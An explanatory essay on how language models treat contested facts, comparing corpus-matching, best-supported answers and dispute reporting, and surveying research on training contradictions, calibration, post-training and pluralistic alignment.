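# Contested facts in language models: match the training text, name the best-supported answer, or report the dispute

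## What are the three targets, and where do they give different answers?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, called its training corpus. People increasingly use these models to look things up, but the corpus sometimes contains conflicting answers. For example, one biography might give a person's birth year as 1871 and another as 1873. A fact is contested when the available texts give incompatible answers about it, whatever the reason.

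A developer has three main options for how a model should handle a contested fact. The model can match the corpus, giving each answer as often as the texts do, so that different users get different answers. It can commit to the best-supported answer, which is the most probable one after weighing the sources for reliability and independence. Or it can report the dispute by telling the user that sources disagree. The choice hardly matters when the texts all agree and are correct.

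The text that models train on sometimes contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) drew 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia, a standard part of training corpora. They confirmed by hand that 23 of them, or 3.3% (give or take 1.7 points), contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopedia. This is a lower bound, because their search tool misses some conflicts. History articles had the highest rate. In a separate set of 331 contradictions, more than half concerned numbers, and 23% involved a difference of a single unit, often one year. Larger errors also occur. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, but a Wikipedia table dated the title to 1492, the year he was born.

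### Why texts disagree

Mistakes like that one are only part of the story. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, had trained annotators sort 458 search queries by the kind of conflict in the results, and Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, give a similar breakdown for training text. Between them they cover five causes:

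- **Error.** The fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* began on April 4, 2017. One page gives May 30, the day it ended.
- **Outdated information.** Pages from 2020 name Boris Johnson as the British prime minister, and pages from late 2022 name Rishi Sunak.
- **Ambiguity.** Asked when Toyota "first" came, search results offer 1933, 1937 and 1955. The dates belong to different events in the company's history, and no page need be wrong.
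- **Open research.** Studies reach opposite findings on whether paracetamol works better than a placebo.
- **Difference of values.** People disagree about whether one should donate blood, and no record would settle it.

Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation among their 458 queries. That figure is probably a poor guide to training text, because they chose the queries deliberately and looked only at top search results, where, as they point out, the search engine has already pushed down the worst pages. Text scraped from the web in bulk has had much less of that filtering.

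A disputed birth year is a convenient test case because it has a true answer. A person is born once, so at most one of the dates is right, and the dispute normally counts as error.

### How text turns into probabilities over answers

During training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Ye and colleagues use the example "The president of the United States in 2024 is Biden". Training on this sentence raises the probability of "Biden" after the words that precede it. When the model answers a question, it uses the question as the opening words and assigns a probability to each possible answer, written *p*(answer | question).

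When a corpus contains several answers to one question, training on each document raises the probability of that document's answer, and the procedure doesn't check the document's source or age. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so if a corpus splits 70 to 30 between two answers, a perfect predictor would assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Real models don't necessarily match these frequencies. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) starts from the observation that they tend to favor the correct answer even when documents contradict each other.

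A model with only this training is a base model. Assistants also go through post-training, and Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that this changes the task. Developers first train the model on examples of helpful responses, then use reinforcement learning to favour responses that score well. Each score applies to a single response rather than to a distribution of responses, so the model maximises its score by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring one. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model, which weakens this effect. Wagner and Abend's example is a biased coin. A base model's probability for "heads" reflects how people write about coins. An assistant trying to predict the toss correctly should say "heads" every time, even if heads comes up on only 60% of tosses. A user who wants to know the 60% figure has to get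 the model to state it in its response.

Earlier research roughly fits this picture. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarizes that research as finding that base models are well calibrated (about 70% of the answers to which they assign 70% probability are right) and that post-training makes their calibration worse. The paper also notes that researchers had tested post-trained models only in chat format, so it is unclear how much of the decline comes from the format.

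### One birth year, four behaviours

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents that give an explorer's birth year. Seventy give 1871, all copied from one encyclopedia, and thirty give 1873, based on three independent records. The corpus share of 1871, the fraction of these documents that assert it, is 70%. But the seventy copies count as only one source, so suppose that weighing the sources properly gives 1873 a probability of 0.8 and 1871 a probability of 0.2. A user asks when the explorer was born.

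| Behaviour | What one user reads | What 100 users read |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by corpus share (matching the corpus) | "1871" or "1873", by chance | About 70 read 1871, about 30 read 1873 |
| Always giving the majority answer | "1871" | All read 1871 |
| Always giving the best-supported answer | "1873" | All read 1873 |
| Reporting the dispute | "Sources disagree. Most give 1871, but they all copy one encyclopedia. Three independent records point to 1873, which is probably right." | All read the same account |

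The table has four rows for three targets because the majority answer, the one with the largest corpus share, is easily mistaken for two of the others. People describe a model as "just repeating its training data" both when it samples by corpus share and when it always gives the majority answer. Yet sampling gives the minority date, 1873, to about 30 users in 100, while the majority rule gives it to none. A developer can switch a model from the first behaviour to the second without retraining, by setting it to pick its most probable answer each time instead of drawing at random. The majority rule makes the fewest errors if the corpus itself is the answer key, but its answer can still be wrong when the documents share a mistake.

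It is also hard to tell from a model's outputs whether it gives the majority answer or the best-supported answer. Both are one firm date, the same on every run, and on most questions they are the same date. Only a case like the explorer's, where the date given in more documents has weaker evidence, shows which rule a model follows.

A model that always gives the same answer may not be giving the most frequent one in its training text. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one example from each of 96 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 63% of responses, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen answers in proportion to word frequency. But in only 14 categories did the models' most common answer also have the highest word frequency of the answers given. When asked for a vegetable, the models said "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato",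 which is more common in ordinary text, in only 4 of 828 answers. These results do not transfer directly to birth years, because naming a vegetable is a free choice and word frequency is a crude stand-in for corpus share.

A model can report a dispute in more or less detail. The simplest version, "some sources give 1871 and others 1873", is accurate but gives the user no basis for choosing between the dates. A fuller version adds the share of sources that give each date, and the version in the table also adds a verdict. A model can also include a stated probability, which is a number written in the answer itself, as in "1873, with a probability of about 80%".

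### Describing a split is not the same as reproducing it

If 70% of the documents give 1871, a model that matches the corpus answers 1871 in about 70% of its runs. It doesn't have to mention a percentage, so the 70% can be seen only by counting answers across many runs. A model that writes "70% of the documents give 1871" every time is reporting on its sources rather than matching the corpus, because its output never varies.

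Current training methods separate the ability to describe a distribution from the ability to sample from it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between options A and B with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In 200 separate runs, it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the percentages affected its choice, but it never produced the requested mixture. When asked in a single run to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

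That last result is less impressive because the prompt already contained the numbers. A harder test in the same paper used 100 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, without telling the model how the public's answers were split. Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between two distributions, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The error was 0.22 when they asked the model to describe the public's answers in a single request, and 0.46 when they had it answer as 100 different simulated respondents and added up the results.

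They also compared base models with their post-trained versions. On a 70/30 target, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B missed by only 0.03 and 0.08. Both post-trained versions missed by 0.30, the same error as always giving the likelier option. Llama-3.1-8B's error on this target fell from 0.15 to 0.02 after post-training, but averaged over five targets, all three families got worse. In OLMo-2, whose developers have released every training stage, the average error rose at each step of post-training, from 0.236 to 0.442. The prompt stated each target split, so the experiments do not measure how faithfully a model reproduces a split it learned from documents. They do suggest that current post-training makes it harder to build an assistant that matches the corpus, and that getting an assistant to state the shares would be easier.

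### What "70%" might mean

Suppose an answer attaches "70%" to the year 1871. The figure could be a share of documents, a share of experts, or the probability that 1871 is true. In the explorer's case, the share of documents is 70% and the probability is 20%. If ten historians have examined the records and nine of them accept 1873, the share of experts for 1871 is 10%. An answer that gives the 70% in words that suggest a probability misleads the user by fifty percentage points, even though 70% is the correct share of documents.

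Wagner and Abend imagine a model that answers questions about the Earth's shape by sampling from a distribution based on a 2022 survey of American adults: 80% "round", 10% "flat" and 10% "not sure". In about one conversation in ten, this model asserts without qualification that the Earth is flat. They would have it always answer that most people think the Earth is round and that a minority believes otherwise despite the scientific evidence. They object that a user who gets one sampled view never learns that there were others, which is a problem even when every view deserves consideration. They also object that the share of people who hold a view is not the probability that it is true, and that a model with access to the evidence has no reason to give a flat Earth a 10% probability. Text is a worse basis for the distribution than a survey, because writers mention the unusual and skip the obvious,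 which skews the sample of what people believe.

The share of experts is usually a better guide to the truth than the share of documents, though experts copy one another too.

The probability that the model generates an answer is easy to confuse with these numbers. Wagner and Abend discuss the question of when the economist Mark Bils was born. A model that is unsure of the date, but has no better candidate, should still give the same date on every run if the goal is to be right as often as possible. Its generation probability would then be close to 100%, while its confidence might be far lower. In their view, researchers who read generation probability as confidence have made a category error, and what looks like overconfidence is partly an effect of the measurement.

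### Truthful and honest

A truthful model avoids asserting falsehoods. An honest model asserts only what it believes, with the confidence it has.

The distinction comes from *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), which judges truthfulness by comparing a system's statements with the world, and honesty by comparing them with the system's own beliefs. Evans and colleagues leave open how to ascribe beliefs to a model, and doubt that the models of 2021 had much in the way of beliefs. If the explorer was born in 1871, a model that believes 1873 and says "probably 1873" is honest, but its best guess is wrong. If the explorer was born in 1873, a model that believes this but says "1871" because most documents give that year is neither truthful nor honest.

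A model that gives no answer satisfies both definitions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built from common misconceptions, counts "I don't know" as truthful, so it scores informativeness separately. The same paper introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes that answer likely. If the explorer was born in 1873, "1871" is a clear example.

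*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave, uses these words differently. It defines "truthful" as sincerely asserting only what one believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues would call "honest". It separately requires Claude to be "calibrated", which means conveying beliefs with neither more nor less confidence than it has.

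## What does a model trained on contradictory text learn to say?

Next-token training pushes a model toward matching its training text. A short calculation shows why, but it rests on several assumptions. When researchers train models on deliberately contradictory text, the models match it in only some cases.

### Why the loss is lowest at 70/30

In the explorer example, seventy documents give 1871 and thirty give 1873. Let *q* be the probability that the model assigns to 1871, and suppose for simplicity that it assigns the rest, 1 − *q*, to 1873.

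For each document, the training procedure computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the year in that document. The loss is close to zero if that probability was close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The average over the hundred documents is the cross-entropy:

L(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

Its slope is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which equals zero only at *q* = 0.7. The curve bends upward everywhere, so this is the minimum.

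| Probability on 1871 | Average loss | What the model is doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | Matching the corpus |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | Treating the years as equally likely |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | Nearly always giving the majority answer |
| 0.20 | 1.19 | Giving each year the probability that it is true |
| 0.01 | 3.23 | Nearly always giving the best-supported answer |

Always giving the best-supported answer has the highest loss in the table, because the model then assigns almost no probability to what seventy of the documents contain.

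The model balances at 0.7 because a document moves it further when the model gave that document's answer a low probability. At *q* = 0.7, each 1871 document pushes the model toward 1871 with a strength of 0.3 (measured on the log-odds scale), and each 1873 document pushes it toward 1873 with a strength of 0.7. Seventy pushes of 0.3 and thirty pushes of 0.7 both total 21, so they cancel.

With more than two answers, the loss equals the entropy of the corpus split, which the model can't change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the split and the model's probabilities. That divergence is zero when the model's probabilities match the split and positive otherwise.

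A developer who wants the model to give different probabilities therefore has to change the training text or add a different kind of training. Ye and colleagues consider having another model summarize each conflict before training, so the corpus contains only one standard answer. They doubt this is worth the cost when a corpus can be as large as the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.

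### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the same words precede the year in every document. Suppose instead that the seventy copies open with the encyclopedia's phrasing and the other thirty documents mention a parish register. A model would then minimize its loss by answering 1871 after the encyclopedia's phrasing and 1873 after any mention of the register. A user's question may resemble neither, and the calculation doesn't determine the model's answer in that case.

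It also assumes that the model has enough capacity and training to learn the frequencies. A model that has only half learned a fact will put some probability on years that appear in no document.

The order of the documents matters too. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, then continued training on the same sentences with a new answer substituted. Although both answers appeared in the same number of sentences, the models switched to the new one and practically stopped giving the old one. But when asked whether a particular answer was correct, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is most likely when a developer updates a finished model with newer text, because that text seldom mentions that the old answer is out of date.

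The least realistic assumption is that a model learns each fact separately, without generalizing from others. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that models trained on generated documents asserting a false fact typically began to adopt it after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that less plausible facts took more. Variety also mattered in some cases. With the amount of training held fixed, reducing the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered one measure of belief in one of the facts from 80% to 50%. More plausible facts needed much less variety. So the number of documents doesn't by itself predict what a model will say, and seventy copies of one text may have less effect than seventy different texts.

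Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that writing style also matters. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two incompatible life stories, with five texts for each story. One story might be written in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. After training on these texts, LLaMA-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the newspaper version of a birth date than to the novel version 80% of the time, even though both versions were equally common in the corpus. The average over five kinds of facts was 64%. For birth dates, the model also assigned a higher probability to the version in correctly spelled texts than to the one in misspelled texts 75% of the time.

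Li and colleagues then varied the ratio of supporting texts to find out where such preferences come from. They attached invented newspaper names to the biographies and divided the newspapers into two groups. For some people, extra biographies supported the two groups' versions in ratios from 5:5 to 9:1. For the remaining people, each group had a single biography, with no further evidence. At 5:5, the model hardly preferred either group. As the ratio rose, it increasingly favored the first group's version for the remaining people too. It had learned which newspapers usually agreed with the majority and applied this to new cases. The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style, since the model came to favor novels when they agreed with the majority 9 times out of 10.

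This is a step toward weighing sources by reliability, but agreement with other texts is a crude measure of reliability. The experiment did not distinguish independent confirmation from copying. If many texts also copy the explorer's encyclopedia on other subjects, a model could come to treat it as reliable for that reason alone.

### Does training favor the correct answer?

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov tested whether models favor correct answers when correct and wrong answers appear equally often in the training text. The main corpora contained 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. For example, a problem might be to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x, with the correct solution ending in 2x + 15 and the wrong one in 2x + 11. Krestnikov trained small transformers (the standard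 architecture for language models) on these corpora from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

In one version of the corpus the errors were random, and in another they all followed one false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This pairwise test overstates the preference for truth. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error a wrong solution will contain. If ten errors are possible, it might assign 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each wrong one. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model gives correct and incorrect solutions the same total probability.

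Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors)

A model that matches the corpus scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. The largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random errors. A second corpus, built differently, gave 59.4%. On the same model, comparing the correct solution only with the error that appeared in the corpus gave 77.6%, and the usual pairwise test gave 87.4%. The pairwise measures therefore overstated the excess over 50% by a factor of three to four.

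The smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, from 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters to 44.1% at 26 million. Small models also give some probability to solutions they have never seen, so these scores aren't evidence that the models favored errors. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% even after training on text with no errors. On the second corpus, models with 12 million or more parameters favored correct solutions.

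Models of every size showed no preference for the truth when the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule. They scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. Most of the gap below 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. When the solutions were equal in length, the models scored between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov also ran larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and added a third kind of error that followed a pattern a model could learn. The generator produced a wrong product by adding one of ten fixed numbers to the correct product, and the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which it added.

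| Errors in the corpus | Correct answer's share, 418M to 3.08B parameters |
|---|---|
| Random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| Varied, but predictable from one digit | 43.1% to 44.7% |
| None | 96.4% to 99.0% |

When the choice of error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the score was just below 50%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models didn't learn the pattern, and the score rose above 50% again. So the models discounted errors they could not predict, but not errors with a learnable pattern. It's less clear that they favored the predictable errors. When the correct answer was compared only with the specific error that fit the pattern, it still had 65.1% of the probability in the 474-million-parameter model. The low overall share may only mean that the model was less confident in the correct answer.

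### When the wrong answers outnumber the right ones

Krestnikov also varied the ratio of correct to incorrect solutions. With one consistent false rule, the smallest model followed the majority. It gave the wrong solution the higher probability in 72% of cases when 60% of the corpus was wrong, 85% when 70% was wrong, and 90% when 80% was wrong. The pairwise test's usual flaw doesn't affect these figures, because a single rule produces only one wrong solution per problem. But they aren't estimates of the model's probabilities, since a model that matched the corpus frequencies perfectly would give the wrong solution the higher probability in every case once wrong solutions were the majority.

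Random errors did less damage. With two wrong solutions for each correct one, a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 33.3%, and the model with 86 million parameters gave it 44.9%. With four wrong solutions, matching would give 20%, and the model gave 36.1%. The remaining 63.9% was spread over about eight possible errors per problem, so the correct solution could easily be the most probable one even at 36.1%.

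How scattered the errors are therefore matters for models that always pick their most probable answer. Krestnikov tested the 86-million-parameter models this way after training them on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. They solved 52.8% of problems correctly when the training errors were random and 35.5% when the errors followed one rule.

The explorer's case resembles the consistent rule, because all seventy copies contain the same wrong year and the correct one doesn't benefit from errors being scattered. It may be even harder than the mathematics problems, since a model can learn the rules of calculation from other problems but mostly has to memorize a birth year, apart from clues such as the person's age at death. Krestnikov got a similar result on real text by consistently replacing names throughout a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, for example changing every "France" to "Japan".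 Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs gave the original the higher probability in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### An explanation that the author withdrew

Krestnikov originally explained models' preference for the truth in terms of compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, and one set of correct rules takes less space to store than a long list of unrelated errors. On this view, models favor the truth because it is the simpler explanation of the data. The theory predicts that the preference grows as the false system becomes more complicated.

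Two experiments seemed to confirm that preference depends on the complexity of the false system. In one, Krestnikov raised the number of false rules per problem type from one to ten, and the correct solution's success rate in the pairwise test rose from 47% to 90%. But its summed share stayed at about 48% with two rules and fell to 38.7% with ten. The other experiment kept a single false rule and varied the number of constants in it from 1 to 64. In the largest model, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when scored against the one error in the corpus, but fell slightly, to 51.3%, when scored against all the errors the rule could produce. Both apparent confirmations arose because the model spread its probability over errors it couldn't distinguish, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

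The simplest rule in the second experiment was also a single consistent falsehood, yet the correct answer scored above 50% at every model size. That rule made only the first multiplication wrong and left the rest of the solution correct. So consistency isn't always enough to make a model favor an error over the correct answer, and the experiments don't establish what else matters.

Other evidence also suggests that training doesn't steadily improve a model's ability to tell what is true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested successive snapshots of the OLMo 3 models on common misconceptions and on claims that sound false but are true, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance jumped up and down between snapshots, as the models alternated between favoring what is true and favoring what only sounds true.

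### Two biographies of one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) tested a case more like the disputed birth year. They wrote biographies of 2,000 fictional people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. They then continued training four existing models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on all the biographies.

The models came close to matching the corpus. On average, GPT-2 XL gave the two versions probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and Qwen3-4B gave them 0.37 and 0.37. The other two models split their probability between the versions about as evenly. The remaining probability went to other answers, as one would expect of a model that has learned the facts imperfectly. Models trained without the second biographies gave the single version a probability of 0.60 to 0.66.

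An even split in the probabilities didn't always mean that the competing answers were close on a particular prompt. Pham and colleagues worded each prompt in five ways and noted the model's most probable answer. For 49% of the people in GPT-2 XL, and 65% to 69% in the other models, each competing answer came first under at least one wording. Removing random sampling would therefore still not give a developer one consistent answer. Two users who phrase the same question differently could be given different universities, each stated as a fact.

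The researchers also looked for where in the network the conflict arises. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state after each layer into a provisional prediction. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, these predictions grew steadily more certain through the middle layers, with or without the conflict. From layer 40, they became still more certain in the model without the conflict but less certain in the model with it, as the competing answer gained probability. In the other three models, the conflict also appeared only in the last few layers.

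Pham and colleagues then tried to switch a model's answer from one version to the other by changing its internal state as it answered. One method copied in a layer's output from a model that had never seen the second biography. At the best single layer, this switched the answer in 21% of cases in GPT-2 XL and in 59% to 67% of cases in the other models.

More precise changes worked better. Each layer contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier words to the current position. When the researchers amplified the 30 heads that contributed most to the desired answer, the model switched to that answer in 84% to 99% of cases. They repeated the experiment with real people and events, adding altered versions of the facts to the training text. The questions had answers that are stable, change over time or are in dispute. The success rate fell to between 48% and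 78%. A likely reason is that the real facts had already appeared many times in the models' training text, in proportions that nobody controlled.

The heads that mattered varied from case to case. Changing only the heads that were important in at least half the cases switched the answer at most 52% of the time for the fictional people and 29% for the real ones. Pham and colleagues conclude that models probably have no general mechanism for resolving conflicts. Separate pathways seem to retrieve each version, and the prompt determines which signal is stronger. Their search was fairly coarse, though, and could have missed a shared mechanism.

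These methods let a researcher choose which answer the model gives, but someone has to know beforehand which answer is right. The study also used only an even split, so it can't show whether a corpus split 70/30 would produce probabilities near 0.7 and 0.3.

### Assistants don't sample by frequency

Post-training changes how often a model gives each answer, as GPT-4o's failure to produce a 70/30 mixture showed. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports similar behavior in newer models. When told to choose between two actions with unequal probabilities and to answer immediately, Google's Gemma 4 picked the more likely action in all 23,040 trials. People tend to match the probabilities in comparable tasks.

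Models can also err by favoring the less likely option. Nvidia's Nemotron tended to choose whichever action the prompt gave a probability for, and picked it 56% of the time even when the stated probability was 1%. These prompts stated the probabilities, so the models didn't have to recall them from training text.

*The One-Word Census* tested assistants without stating any probabilities. Their top answers averaged 63% of responses, compared with the 12% that word frequency predicts. When asked to pick a word without being given a category, the assistants answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

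To find out when this concentration arises, the census also tested snapshots of open models taken between training stages. The base model of OLMo 3.1 32B gave the assistants' most common answer 23% of the time. This rose to 54% after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example responses, and to 57% after the later stages. Part of the increase comes from the model learning to answer the question at all, since base models often just continue the text. However, the base model already ranked the assistants' most common answer first among the leading candidates in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning didn't raise that percentage, but it made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked highest.

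How often an assistant repeats the same answer depends on the developer's choices. DeepSeek built two of the assistants, v3-0324 and the later v3.2, on the same base model. v3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs for 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so for only 7.

The census is weaker evidence about contested facts, partly because word frequency is a crude measure of corpus share. "Potato" may be common because it appears in recipes, yet rarely be the reply when someone asks for a vegetable. The base model's rankings suggest that many of the winning answers were already common replies in the training text, so the 12% baseline probably overstates the gap.

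People are a more relevant baseline, although an imperfect one. In older surveys, mostly of American students, 31% of people named oak first when asked for a type of tree, while assistants answered oak 95% of the time. Across 20 categories, the top answer averaged 36% among people and 69% among assistants. If written answers are about as varied as spoken ones, assistants favor the top answer far more than their training text does.

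Even so, naming a tree is a free choice, so the census can't show how an assistant comes to give one birth year. That would take an experiment that controls how many documents give each year and follows the model through post-training. Krestnikov and Pham and colleagues only controlled the documents, and the census only followed post-training.

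## What can be said for matching the corpus?

Current post-training works against matching the corpus, but there are reasons to want models to match it. The first comes from research that uses language models as stand-ins for people.

### Simulating what people write

A social scientist might test a questionnaire on a simulated public before paying to survey real people. The simulation is useful only if it reproduces people's answers, including their mistakes. In the explorer's case, where 70% of the documents give 1871 but the evidence favors 1873, a historian might want to know how a typical web page dates the birth. A model that always writes 1873 would misreport what the web pages say, even though 1873 is probably the correct year.

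*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) shows that a simulation can be too accurate. Its experiment drew on Francis Galton's 1907 report of 787 guesses of an ox's weight. The median guess was less than 1% off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. In the experiment, simulated participants answered ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. With the most extreme of six models, most participants got all ten exactly right. Real crowds don't do that, and the distortion grew as models became larger and more aligned.

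Newer models are still poor stand-ins for people. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) summarizes research showing that simulated samples vary too little and caricature groups. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave six models profiles of 391 people in the UK, and none of the models reproduced those people's initial opinions on three topics. Beliefs about facts are also hard to simulate. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) had models simulate how survey respondents judge misinformation. The models' answers captured the broad distribution but correlated only modestly with those of the real respondents.

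These results are evidence against current models more than against the aim of matching the corpus, and special training may help. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned base models on tasks where the target is a whole distribution, such as modeling people's varied opinions or drawing random numbers. The resulting models often matched new distributions better than either the base models or the standard assistants did.

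### Neutrality and minority answers

Matching also seems to spare the developer from judging disputes, because the model repeats what people have written in the proportions in which they wrote it. For a model to give the best-supported answer, someone has to decide that seventy copies of an encyclopedia count for less than three independent records. Making such decisions on every subject people ask about would make a few companies the judges of history, medicine and politics.

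Matching the corpus also keeps the minority answer in later training data, which matters if the minority is right. Suppose people use the model to write 100 new documents about the explorer, and these join the original 100 in the next training corpus. If the model matches the corpus, the share of documents that give 1871 stays at about 70%. If it always gives the majority answer, the share rises to 85% without any new evidence. If it always gives 1873, the share falls to 35%, which is an improvement only if the developer weighed the sources correctly.

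There is some evidence that models narrow what people read. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, collected 1.7 million responses from 27 models on 155 topics and grouped the claims by meaning. They measured variety as the exponential of the entropy, which can be read as an effective number of equally common claims. By this measure, a 70/30 split between two birth years counts as 1.84 answers, and giving the same year every time counts as 1. Variety rose over three years of model releases, but every system was less varied than the top 40 Google results. The study counted distinct claims whether or not they were true, and two claims can differ without conflicting, so its results are only indirect evidence about contested facts. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, likewise found that leading models often reduce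 a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to be pluralistic, meaning able to represent diverse values and perspectives. One of them is to match a population. The table applies all three to the explorer and to a question about city streets adapted from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026).

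| Kind | Definition | "Should the city expand car-free streets?" | "When was the explorer born?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional | The model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is | Gives each of three positions as often as residents hold it, say 50%, 30% and 20% | 1871 in 70% of runs, 1873 in 30% |
| Overton | The response contains every reasonable answer | Sets out all three positions in one response | Gives both years in one response |
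| Steerable | The model faithfully reflects a perspective that it has been asked to adopt | Puts access for people with limited mobility first, if asked to | Gives 1871, if asked to follow the encyclopedia |

The second name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

In Sorensen and colleagues' scheme, matching the corpus is distributional pluralism with the corpus's writers as the population. Reporting the dispute resembles Overton pluralism, although an Overton answer doesn't have to say which view is better supported. The scheme has no category for committing to the best-supported answer, which is unsurprising because Sorensen and colleagues see less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective.

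### Does the distributional kind carry over to facts?

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer is supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or by a significant part of the population. A disputed birth year is hard to classify this way. Only one year can be right, but perhaps nobody can conclusively verify which, so both could count as reasonable.

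If half the residents want more car-free streets, a model meant to represent the residents does so accurately by giving that answer half the time. When documents disagree about an explorer's birth year, the split between them is only weak evidence of the correct year. Matching the distribution of views therefore works for questions about what people say or believe about a fact, but not for questions about the fact itself.

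Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a proportional model repeats common opinions often, even when they are harmful. They suggest first limiting the model to reasonable answers. This may work for opinions, but the definition of "reasonable" allows an answer just because it is popular, so a widespread factual mistake would pass. A stricter filter would have to rely on evidence, and someone would have to judge that evidence, which matching was meant to avoid.

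### One user sees one answer

The minority answer stays visible only to someone who looks at many answers. Wagner and Abend object to sampling because most users ask only once.

A user could find the second year by asking again. With a 70/30 split, someone who asks three times has a 63% chance of seeing both years, and someone who asks five times has an 83% chance. If the minority answer has a share of only 5%, the chance of seeing it in five attempts is just 23%. And a user who has received a plain, confident date has no reason to repeat the question. Some people would eventually compare answers and discover the conflict, so society would still benefit. But if the model gave both years in a single answer, every user would learn of the conflict at once, and both years would stay in circulation just as well.

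### What does the corpus count?

The appeal to neutrality assumes that shares of the documents in a corpus measure something about people, but the share for 1871 depends heavily on how one counts the documents. Suppose seventy different people posted the word-for-word copies of the encyclopedia entry, while one local historian wrote twenty of the thirty documents that give 1873 and ten other people wrote one each.

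| What is counted | Share for 1871 |
|---|---|
| Documents | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| Documents, after removing exact copies | 1 of 31, or 3% |
| Authors | 70 of 81, or 86% |
| Original sources | 1 of 4, or 25% |

None of these counts includes people who have a view but never wrote about it. Wu and Bodhwani describe a similar problem with combining models of different perspectives. If each model gets equal weight, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence, even though nobody has changed their mind.

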